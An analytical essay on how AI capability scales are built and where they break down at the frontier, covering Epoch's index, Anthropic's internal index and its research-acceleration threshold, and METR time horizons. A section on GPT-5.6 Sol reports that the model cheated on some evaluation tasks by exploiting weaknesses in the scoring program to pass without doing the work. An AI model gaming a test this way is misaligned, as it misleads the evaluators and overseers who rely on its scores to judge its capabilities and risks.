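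A scale can also take its unit from how many people are able to do a task. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define the level of an item as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is a base that they estimate for each of 18 skills and kinds of knowledge. With a base of 10, one person in ten can do an item at level 1 and one in 100,000 an item at level 5.

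Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the team starts from published results, including those of the school tests PISA and TIMSS. It describes the people tested and the world population to a language model, which estimates how the success rate would change if the world population took the test. To check the method, the team used results from subgroups to predict those of whole samples, and the best prompts had low errors.

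These checks provide little evidence about the top levels. A sample of 10,000 test takers would contain, on average, only 0.1 people who could do an item at level 5, so the language model has to supply almost all of the estimate. The rubric for assigning items to levels, which comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), also puts everything at level 5 or above in a single category, "5+". Even with a finer rubric, the scale would end near level 9.9 in base 10, where only one living person would succeed, because a task that nobody can do has no finite level.

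Each step up this scale divides the number of people who succeed by the same factor, but other conventions would space the levels differently. On an IQ-type scale, which assumes a bell curve, going from one person in 10 to one in 100 takes about 16 points, while going from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 takes about 8.

### A unit based on search effort

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, wants a scale that depends on neither people nor the models under test. His items are sequences to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the pattern is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The difficulty of an item, in bits, is

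c + log₂ τ

Here c measures how improbable the description of the pattern is under a small language model that has read the visible part of the sequence, and τ is the number of tokens the model needs to work out the continuation. A description with c = 30 bits and τ = 1,024 tokens has a difficulty of 40 bits. Each further bit doubles the effort of a systematic search for the answer.

Since the examiner starts from the pattern, an item's difficulty is known before any model has solved it. This is an advantage above the hardest calibrated items, where every other method requires a model to pass the item first. Hernández-Orallo gave a first set of items to twelve models and found a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and performance. The models' abilities correlated at 0.76 with their scores on Epoch's index. He reports a range of about 190 bits in which he can certify items beyond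 the strongest model he tested.

The method is still anchored to a small language model, which determines how many bits each description takes. A different model would assign low probabilities to different descriptions. The calculation also uses the lowest bit count that a search has found, so an item may be easier than its score indicates. A bit has a clear meaning for a systematic search, but a model that recognises the pattern at once doesn't search that way. Only results can show whether 100 extra bits are as large a step for such a model at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

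### A new scale with every version

Artificial Analysis does not try to keep one scale across versions of its Intelligence Index. When it replaces benchmarks in the index, it publishes new scores for current models without linking the new version to the old. On 1 September 2026, it gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured. Six days later it introduced version 4.3, on which Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 53. Astra had scored 61 on version 4.1.1.

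The advantage is that the company can drop benchmarks as soon as they stop separating the leading models. All models in the current table have taken the same tests, so comparing them doesn't depend on a chain of uncertain links, and the approach has no drawback for someone who only wants to choose a model today.

A chart that combined the two versions, however, would show Fable 5.1 losing 13 points even though the model hadn't changed. A simple conversion can't fix this. Fable 5.1's score of 66 appeared two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra, so it probably comes from the same version as Astra's 61. If so, a 53 on the new version corresponds to both 61 and 66 on the old one, because the new tests closed the gap between the two models as well as lowering their scores. Analysts could still link the versions by treating them as two benchmarks, if enough models of different ability had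 scores on both.

### Equal steps at the top

Shifting and stretching a scale doesn't change the ratio between two gaps on it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the ability of frontier models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Different anchors would change these numbers, but the second rate would still be about twice the first.

Stretching the scale unevenly could change that ratio without changing any predicted score. Suppose an analyst leaves Epoch's scale as it is up to 160 and doubles all distances above that point. A model at 165 moves to 170, and a benchmark of difficulty 164 moves to 168. If the analyst adjusts the response curves to match, every model keeps the same predicted score on every benchmark. The same is true of any stretch that preserves the order of the models, so no one could tell from a table of passes and failures which scale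 is right.

Assuming that the curves are logistic rules out the second scale. A curve is logistic on both scales only if its log-odds rise in a straight line on both, which requires the new scale to be a shifted and evenly stretched copy of the old one.

Even analysts who accept the logistic curve can write the same fit in another way. For benchmarks with a slope of 0.2, they could replace each ability θ with a strength, exp(0.2θ), and each difficulty with exp(0.2 × difficulty). The odds of a pass are then the model's strength divided by the benchmark's transformed difficulty. The predictions are identical, but a steady rise of 14 points a year in ability becomes a sixteenfold increase in strength every year, so the chart shows an exponential curve instead of a straight line. Human working time, used as a unit, also grows roughly exponentially with ability.

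One could reasonably reply that a curve deserves some trust if it predicts scores it has not seen. In the invented link through models at 158 and 161, the logistic curve predicted that a third model at 164 would score 26%. If that model scored 60%, it would be evidence against equal spacing, or against the assumption that the new benchmark measures the same ability. Many successful predictions of this kind would give equal steps a practical meaning, because the same gain in ability would raise the log-odds by the same amount on old and new tests with the same slope.

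Ho and colleagues compared two ways of relating ability to benchmark score: a logistic curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. Both predicted held-out scores about equally well, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. Going from 85% to 95% takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but three times as much on the logistic curve. Past scores therefore support a curve that rises through the middle and flattens somewhere, but they do not yet show how much ability a model must gain to earn the last few percentage points below a benchmark's ceiling.

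When a model has middling scores on some benchmarks, those scores limit how far the two curves' estimates of its ability can differ. Above the hardest calibrated items there is no such limit, so a claim that one gain there was twice as large as another depends on the chosen curve.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* advises readers to check the units before they draw conclusions from a trend. It suggests tracking particular milestones or comparing sample outputs from two models, instead of reducing everything to one number. Data on AI use and its economic effects would also be more meaningful, though they arrive later and are harder to collect. An index score can also be converted back into expected scores on individual benchmarks, as Epoch AI does in a chart. This works well for a model in the middle of the scale, but for a model above nearly all the benchmarks, most of the expected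 scores are close to 100%.

### Moving the anchors upward

As the frontier moves away from GPT-5, Epoch could replace it with a stronger model as the upper anchor. Whether that would make scores at the top more reliable depends on how well the data determine the new anchor's position. Let t be a model's distance from the lower anchor, measured in gaps between the two anchors, so that t is 0 at the lower anchor and 1 at the upper one. If both anchors have independent errors of size e, they cause an error in the model's score of about

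e √((1 − t)² + t²)

With anchors at 130 and 150, a model at 190 has t = 3 and an error of 3.6e. Moving the upper anchor to a model at 170 reduces t to 1.5 and the error to 1.6e, assuming the new anchor is measured as well as the old one. If the new anchor's error were three times as large, the error at 190 would be 4.5e. The move reduces the error at 190 only if the new anchor's error is less than about 2.4 times the old one's.

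A model that has just taken the lead is a poor choice of anchor because its score is still uncertain. In Epoch's September data, Claude Fable 5's interval was almost three times as wide as GPT-5.1's, although part of the width came from the stretch between the existing anchors. Epoch would do better to wait until harder benchmarks and stronger models have narrowed the uncertainty about a candidate. It could then fix that model at its latest estimated score instead of a new round number, which would keep most published scores close to their old values. Any error in that estimate would become part of the scale's definition and would no longer appear in the new anchor's interval.

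Old anchors are useful because many results support them. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, goes further and fixes a set of benchmarks. It first fits ten anchor benchmarks on their own, then holds their values constant while it adds the others. This prevents a new benchmark with only a few results from distorting the older part of the scale. But good new results also can't correct an early mistake, so the paper tests the anchors and repeats the fit with a different set.

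Keeping Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as anchors seems the better choice for Epoch's published series for now, because readers can follow the same scale over time. Comparisons among frontier models can also use a second scale, anchored to a more capable pair of models. Epoch sets the scale after fitting the abilities, so it could report the same results on both scales without refitting.

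## Anthropic's internal index and the score of Claude Mythos Preview

Since April 2026, Anthropic has used its own version of Epoch's index to help judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or if AI progress accelerates to roughly two years' worth in one year for reasons that probably involve automation. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model Anthropic assessed with the index, scored well above the trend of its predecessors, but few benchmarks were hard enough to measure by how much.

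### A private scale with few hard benchmarks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes how the company adapted Epoch's code. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic calls its index the AECI and warns against comparing its scores directly with Epoch's. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scores 155.2 on Epoch's public scale but about 152.5 on Anthropic's, according to *How good is Mythos?*, a post in the newsletter Point Estimate.

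An error in this connection would move Anthropic's models up or down relative to other companies' models. Such an error matters less when Anthropic compares its own models with each other, because it has run many of the same internal tests on them.

The shortage of hard benchmarks affects both kinds of comparison. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, and it calls the supply of benchmarks at the frontier a bottleneck. On 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the model succeeded in all ten attempts at each challenge, so the results set only a lower bound on its ability.

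The published error bars probably understate the problem. Anthropic refits the scale 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The refits resemble one another because they share most of their data. For a simple average, the variance between such samples is only

(1 − 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.25

times the variance of an ordinary bootstrap, which draws a full-sized sample with replacement. The intervals are then half as wide. An ability estimate is more complicated than an average, but unless Anthropic corrects for this effect, its true uncertainty could be about twice what the chart shows.

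### The slope ratio

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots its own models by date and keeps only those that set a new high, each at its best-scoring setting. It then chooses one model as a breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and calculates

slope ratio = late slope / early slope

A ratio of 1 means progress continued at the same pace, and a ratio of 2 means the pace doubled. Anthropic repeated the calculation using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reproduces the slopes, in points per year, from the legend of Anthropic's chart. The last two columns of the table show the approximate effect of lowering Mythos Preview's score by 3 points.

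| Breakpoint | Early slope | Late slope | Ratio | Late slope, score 3 lower | Ratio, score 3 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 49.4 | 3.15 |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 20.9 | 1.35 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | 24.5 | 1.66 |

These two columns are calculated assuming that each late line is an ordinary least-squares fit to the breakpoint model and all later models, plotted by release date. If the early and late lines are constrained to meet at the breakpoint, the last two ratios are up to 0.1 higher.

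With Opus 4.6 as the breakpoint, the late line runs through only two models, released 61 days apart. Three points over 61 days is 18 points a year, which is more than the early slope. The other two late lines include more models, but Mythos Preview is still the last point on each, where a single score affects the slope most. The three ratios are therefore not independent evidence, because the Mythos Preview score raises or lowers all of them.

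A change of 3 points is well within the uncertainty. If the score were 3 points higher instead of lower, the ratios would be about 5.4, 2.4 and 2.3. With either of the two earlier breakpoints, we cannot tell from the data whether the pace doubled.

The ratio of 4.28 is also hard to reproduce. A slope of 67.4 implies a rise of 11 points in 61 days, but on the April chart the two models are only about 8 points apart, at roughly 153 and 161. Anthropic may have used other dates. If the gap is 8 points, lowering Mythos Preview's score by 3 points reduces the ratio to about 2.7.

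### Human research or AI assistance

Anthropic accepts that its progress sped up before Mythos Preview, but it concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. Its most direct evidence is interviews in which the staff behind the advances said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Outsiders can hardly check this. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail but kept the advances themselves secret.

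Anthropic also argues that the slope is a backward-looking measure. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own contribution can only appear in its successors' scores. This is correct, but it limits the index as a warning system, because an acceleration would show up in a successor's score months after Anthropic began using the model that caused it.

A third argument concerns productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though their answers varied widely. Anthropic expects a much smaller effect on overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimates that doubling progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times what staff reported.

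Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated that a fourfold gain would already speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75. The two estimates imply very different safety margins. Suppose that progress rises as a power of productivity:

speedup = gain^e

Anthropic's fortyfold requirement gives e = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, so a fourfold gain would speed up progress by only 30%. Greenblatt's figure gives e = 0.40, in which case a 5.6-fold gain would double the rate of progress. The answer therefore depends on e, which nobody has measured well. The fourfold figure is also weak because it comes from an informal, opt-in poll.

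Finally, Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than staff had first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic concedes that it checked mainly the positive claims, which biases this result because the follow-up would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

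### Objections to the size of the jump

Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. It did use the capability benchmarks it already tracked, and it reports that the ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed families of benchmarks or groups of models. It also refitted the scale at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had at first looked like a break in the trend. But Anthropic concedes in its conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the bend better than it supports any of the three ratios.

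A developer might also optimise its models for its internal tests, which would inflate their scores. That could explain why Anthropic's models score highly on Anthropic's scale, but it would explain a sudden bend only if the practice intensified shortly before Mythos Preview.

*How good is Mythos?* objects that Anthropic's chart contains only Anthropic's models. It uses benchmarks that both Epoch and Anthropic had reported to estimate a public score of 160.4 for Mythos Preview, about one month ahead of the industry's trend (uncertainty range −1 to 3.7 months). Replacing the flawed SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and making a few other additions raises the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead (0.3 to 4.5 months). On Anthropic's chart, the model is five to seven months ahead.

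Memorised answers may have inflated some of the underlying scores. Mythos Preview passed 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI had found faults in at least 16% of the benchmark's problems, so the model must have passed more than half of the faulty ones. Anthropic tested for memorisation and concluded that it was not the main explanation for the improvement.

Zvi argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that it is right to compare Claude models with one another. He is correct for Anthropic's purpose, because the threshold concerns the company's own pace of progress. A developer could double its pace and still only catch up with a competitor. The public estimates also support such an acceleration. They put Mythos Preview 5 to 6 points above Opus 4.6 after two months, or 31 to 38 points a year. That is about twice the earlier pace of Anthropic's models on its own scale. The newsletter's comparison is more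 useful for judging whether the whole industry has accelerated.

The writer Ramez Naam also rescaled Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale, with the help of a Claude model, and found a less impressive jump. His chart gives the wrong score for Claude 3 Opus, but most of its other points match the published scores. More fundamentally, a straight-line conversion can't change the slope ratio. Rescaling can make Mythos Preview look less exceptional beside other companies' models, but removing the bend among Anthropic's models would require different data or a conversion that compresses the top of the scale.

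The dates in the trend are also inconsistent. Mythos Preview enters on the day of its announcement, although Anthropic gave only selected partners access, while most models enter when they become generally available. Dating it 30 days later would reduce the ratio at the Opus 4.6 breakpoint from 4.28 to about 2.9. General release is also an imperfect date, because the company wants to measure the pace of its research, and staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The best solution would be to date every model by when its training finished.

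### Later models on Anthropic's scale

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. In its system card, the company fitted a line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate. In the Mythos Preview card, the slope up to the same breakpoint was 15.7, so the estimated slope depends on the data and the fit even in the well-measured part of the trend.

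In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi takes the result as evidence that Mythos Preview led because it was larger. On this view, Anthropic gained a one-off step by training a bigger model, while progress among models of the usual size continued as before. Opus 4.7 was a poor test of whether Mythos Preview had sped up research, because staff could have used it for at most seven weeks before Opus 4.7 came out.

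The table shows the scores that Anthropic published over the following months.

| System card | Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, May | Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | not given | 11 |
| Opus 4.8, May | Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | not given | 11 |
| Opus 4.8, May | Mythos Preview | 158.3 | not given | 11 |
| Mythos 5, June | Mythos Preview, highest version | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 | not given |
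| Mythos 5, June | Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 67 |
| Opus 5, July | Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 40 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 uses only 11 evaluations for these scores, compared with 25 for earlier launches. Mythos Preview scored 158.3, almost 3 points below its position on the April chart. Opus 4.7 probably moved down too, because the gap between the two models hardly changed, from about 4.5 points in April (implied by their distances from the trend line) to 4.2 in May. The drop therefore does not mean that the slope ratios fell as they do in the calculation above.

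In June, Anthropic released a new model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to selected users, without some of the safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, 2.4 points above the best version of Mythos Preview after about nine weeks, a rate of 14 points a year. Anthropic concluded that progress was following the old trend line again, shifted upward by a single jump. The company argues that if AI had been speeding up research in a compounding way, Mythos 5 should have risen still further above the trend.

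The data support this conclusion only weakly. At twice the old pace, Mythos 5 would have scored about 163.6, well inside its interval. Using the highest of several scores for Mythos Preview also makes the gain look smaller. The June result isn't evidence of further acceleration, but it can't rule out a doubling of the pace over so short a period.

Opus 5 followed in July with 162.1, nominally the highest score so far. Anthropic considers the difference from Mythos 5 too small to count as advancing the frontier, so it left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation. It had included Mythos 5 in June, although that model's interval also overlapped heavily with its predecessor's. The inconsistency is harmless here, since a rise of 0.8 points in six weeks would have flattened the late trend. Opus 5 was the first model of its class to score above the old trend. If it is no larger than earlier Opus models,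 size alone can't explain why Anthropic's recent models lie above that trend. Anthropic does not see a further acceleration in this result but calls the picture inconclusive.

Anthropic was short of sufficiently hard benchmarks throughout. By June, Mythos 5 had passed the top human-based threshold on all but one of the company's automated research tasks. Anthropic had also stopped reporting most tasks that have a maximum score, because they no longer distinguished recent models from one another. METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Anthropic quotes METR's finding that these tasks could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

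Mythos 5 and Opus 5 scored about equally on the overall index and on the original version of one of Anthropic's tasks, but a harder version of that task showed a clear difference between them. The task measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. On the original version, Mythos 5 reached a speedup of 69.6 and Opus 5 reached 68.5. Anthropic then introduced a version that starts from already optimised code, on which Mythos 5 reached 8.4 and Opus 5 reached 14.2.

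### The index in Anthropic's risk judgement

In making these decisions, Anthropic relied most on its staff's daily use of the models, not on the index. It judged that the models were not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In an April survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about Mythos Preview than in its conclusion about any earlier model.

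In April the index showed a possible doubling, and Anthropic used other evidence to argue that AI had not caused it. In June, the company listed Mythos 5's score on the index first among its evidence against a dramatic acceleration. Since the threshold requires AI to be the cause, a steep slope alone isn't enough to meet it, but the absence of a steeper one can still support the company's case. This use of the index is reasonable only if the score is precise enough to reveal an acceleration, which it probably isn't at the top of the scale.

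The other evidence on pace came from Anthropic's internal measures of research acceleration, which it publishes only in part. In June Anthropic described the effect of AI assistance as "well short of" a sustained doubling, and in July it wrote only "short of". The change may mean nothing, but outside readers can't check it against the unpublished measures. Anthropic could make the index more useful by deciding in advance how far above the trend a model must score, and on how many sufficiently hard benchmarks, to count as evidence of acceleration.

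## Task-length scales at METR and the UK AI Security Institute

METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measure AI models in hours of human work instead of index points. They report a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Because difficulty is measured by how long a task takes people, evaluators can place a new task on the scale without a linking model, even if every existing model fails it. They do need a reliable human time for the task, and such times are scarce for the days-long tasks now needed to measure the strongest models.

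### Human time as difficulty

The method is simple. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, evaluators run the model six times on each task and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures, with the logarithm of human working time on the horizontal axis. The curve can be written as

log-odds of success = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

where t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope, the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that this is item response theory with an outside measure of difficulty. Ability is log₂ h and difficulty is log₂ t, so the analyst estimates only the ability and the slope.

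If β is ln 2, or about 0.69, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a horizon of 16 hours has odds of 4 to 1 on a four-hour task, or an 80% success rate. It should pass 94% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Slopes differ between models, but this one is close enough to METR's results to be useful below.

METR obtains the human times by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. The participants have about five years of relevant experience on average but know nothing about the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone already familiar with the code would usually be faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours.

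Nguyen and Fithian report that each task typically has about four human attempts. METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

Even when measured well, the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. In METR's example, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon of a little over two hours is an average over tasks with very different success rates.

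Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, then compared it with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Their fitted curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. A small improvement can therefore move a model's time horizon across most of that fifteenfold range, while moving it from 30 minutes to five hours, a tenfold increase, takes a much larger improvement.

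This finding mostly concerns older models, since frontier models left the flat region in 2025. But there could be another flat stretch among tasks longer than those in the data. The current tasks can't show whether difficulty keeps rising steadily between two days and two weeks of human work.

### The Time Horizon 1.1 suite

In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. However, only 5 of those 31 have measured human times, one fewer than in the original set, and the other 26 rely on estimates.

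The table shows how the change affected some of the 50% horizons, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

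The additional long tasks reduced uncertainty at the top of the scale, as METR intended. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimate with the old suite and 2.3 times with the new one.

The new suite also changed the ratios between models' horizons. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. The trend became steeper because the horizons of the older models in the comparison fell and those of the newer ones rose. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and notes that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It moved its tests to different software at the same time, but found that this accounted for only a small part of the changes.

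A scale based on human time avoids linking models but still depends on the choice of tasks. The fit treats two tasks that each take a person four hours as equally difficult, but a model may solve one easily and be unable to solve the other. Replacing the task it can solve with the one it can't lowers the model's horizon, even though the model and the average human time stay the same.

### Errors in the human times

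METR's curve treats each human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, accounts for the uncertainty in these times, which widens the intervals for the horizons by a modest 14%. A systematic error would have a much larger effect. If the recorded times were all off in the same direction by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 16 hours could be 7 hours or 37.

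Averaging only the successful human attempts underestimates how long tasks take, because people who give up or get a task wrong would presumably have needed longer. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28–47%.

The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because multiplying all the human times by the same factor multiplies all the horizons by that factor without changing the growth rate. Errors that grow with task length would change it. The horizon doubled about 6.5 times between GPT-4 (3.6 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (320 minutes). If the human times for long tasks were twice their true values and those for short tasks were correct, the horizon would really have doubled 5.5 times, and the doubling time would be 18% longer.

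METR's data may contain such an error in the opposite direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, those people would have finished the harder tasks sooner than the people who timed the easier ones would have, and the scale would understate how fast horizons have grown. For the 26 long tasks with estimated times, the error could be in either direction.

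### A corrected penalty in March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected what it calls a regularization mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Regularization is a penalty on large fitted values, like the one in Epoch's early index.

A penalty on the slope would explain why the strongest models moved most. The penalty makes the fitted curve too flat, but the curve still has to match each model's overall success rate. It therefore pivots around the tasks where most of the data lie, and the error grows with distance from them.

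Suppose that these tasks take people about an hour and a model passes 90% of them, which is log-odds of 2.2 (the numbers are invented). With a slope of 0.60 per doubling of task length, the model's success rate falls to 50% after 2.2/0.60, or 3.7 doublings, which gives a horizon of 12.7 hours. If the penalty flattens the slope to 0.55, the horizon becomes 15.9 hours, so removing the mistake lowers the estimate by about 20%. The same correction lowers the horizon only from 1.67 hours to 1.60 for a model that passes 60% of the one-hour tasks, and has no effect for a model that passes exactly half.

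The horizons in the table above date from before the correction. More importantly, a change in slope of less than a tenth, too small to notice in a plot of successes and failures, changed the headline time horizon by hours. A time horizon longer than most of the tasks is partly an extrapolation along the curve.

Nguyen and Fithian find that a curve with one slope shared by all models predicts held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures than METR's version, which fits a slope for each model. A shared slope would also make the estimates for frontier models steadier, because it draws on every model's results rather than just a few failures by the strongest. But the analyst has to assume that new models lose reliability with task length in the same way as old ones.

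### Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR has since marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current suite.

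Five tasks would be too few even if their human times were exact. Suppose a model performs on 16-hour tasks as GPT-5 did on tasks of around two hours, always passing a third of them, always failing a third and passing the rest half the time. Its average success rate on five such tasks would have a standard error of 18 percentage points. With a slope of 0.69, that is slightly more than one doubling of task length, or about a factor of two in either direction. Running the model more often on the same five tasks would not help, because the uncertainty comes from which tasks METR had. With 31 tasks of that length, the factor would fall to about 1.3.

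Shorter tasks add little information about the horizon of such a model. Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, passed 98% of its runs on the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes and 94% on those that take between 16 minutes and about an hour. These results confirm that the model is strong, but they would be nearly the same if its horizon were 24 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the horizon of Opus 4.6. METR calculates the interval by redrawing the tasks at random and fitting the horizon to each draw. The upper bound is far above the estimate because some draws leave out several of the few tasks that the model fails, which makes the fitted horizon very long.

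Mythos Preview has a narrower interval than Opus 4.6, although it is closer to the ceiling and should be harder to measure. When a few long tasks decide the result, the width of the interval depends a good deal on which of them the model failed, so the narrower interval is not a sign of a better measurement.

According to The Decoder, METR maintained that it could still use the suite to distinguish a much more capable model from the publicly known ones. That is plausible, because such a model would pass the remaining long tasks. METR would then know that the model was better but not whether its horizon was 50 hours or 500.

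### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

A few disputed runs can change an estimate, just as a few tasks can. METR's June figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, meaning that it got a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program. The figure is lowest when these runs count as failures and highest when they count as passes.

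The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule can change the estimate as much as a year and a half of progress would.

A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the run as a pass would be misleading, especially if the question is what the model could do for an employer. But counting it as a failure may be equally misleading, because the model might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Underestimating the model is the more serious mistake for someone worried about dangerous capabilities. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions but assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't.

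METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and human reviewers then check the flagged runs. Repairing the task and running it again is better, because nobody then has to guess how to classify the original run. Reclassifying a few runs would barely matter in the middle of the scale, but near the top those runs may include most of the evidence that the model ever fails.

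### The 80% horizon

A model reaches an 80% success rate on shorter tasks than it does 50%, and METR has more of those. The ratio between the two horizons follows from the slope:

50% horizon / 80% horizon = 2^(ln 4 / β)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) reproduces METR's 80% chart, which shows Mythos Preview at about 4 hours, a quarter of the 16 hours that METR gave as the minimum at 50%. METR has dozens of tasks longer than four hours, so it can measure the model's success rate on tasks both shorter and longer than the 80% point.

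A 50% horizon that is 4 to 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon is 2 to 2.5 doublings ahead of it. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon should reach any given length 8 to 10 months after the 50% horizon does, which gives evaluators only that much more time to write longer tasks.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues from this that Mythos Preview had not exhausted the suite. He writes that there was plenty of room left at an 80% success rate and more at 95%, and that users need reliability anyway. He is right about 80%, but higher success rates bring a different problem. With a slope of 0.69, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Tasks that short are cheap, but METR objects that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more of them, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

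Opus 4.6 shows how easily this could happen. On a curve with the same slope and a horizon of 12 hours, it should pass a two-minute task 99.7% of the time, and its 99% horizon should be about seven minutes. But it passed only 98% of its runs on the tasks of up to four minutes. Taken at face value, that figure would mean the model had no 99% horizon within the suite. The failed 2% of runs is equivalent to fewer than two of the 82 tasks, so two broken tasks could account for all of it.

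METR reads a model's 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve, so they are less independent than they appear on separate charts. If every curve had the same slope, each model's 80% horizon would be the same fraction of its 50% horizon.

### Real work at OpenAI

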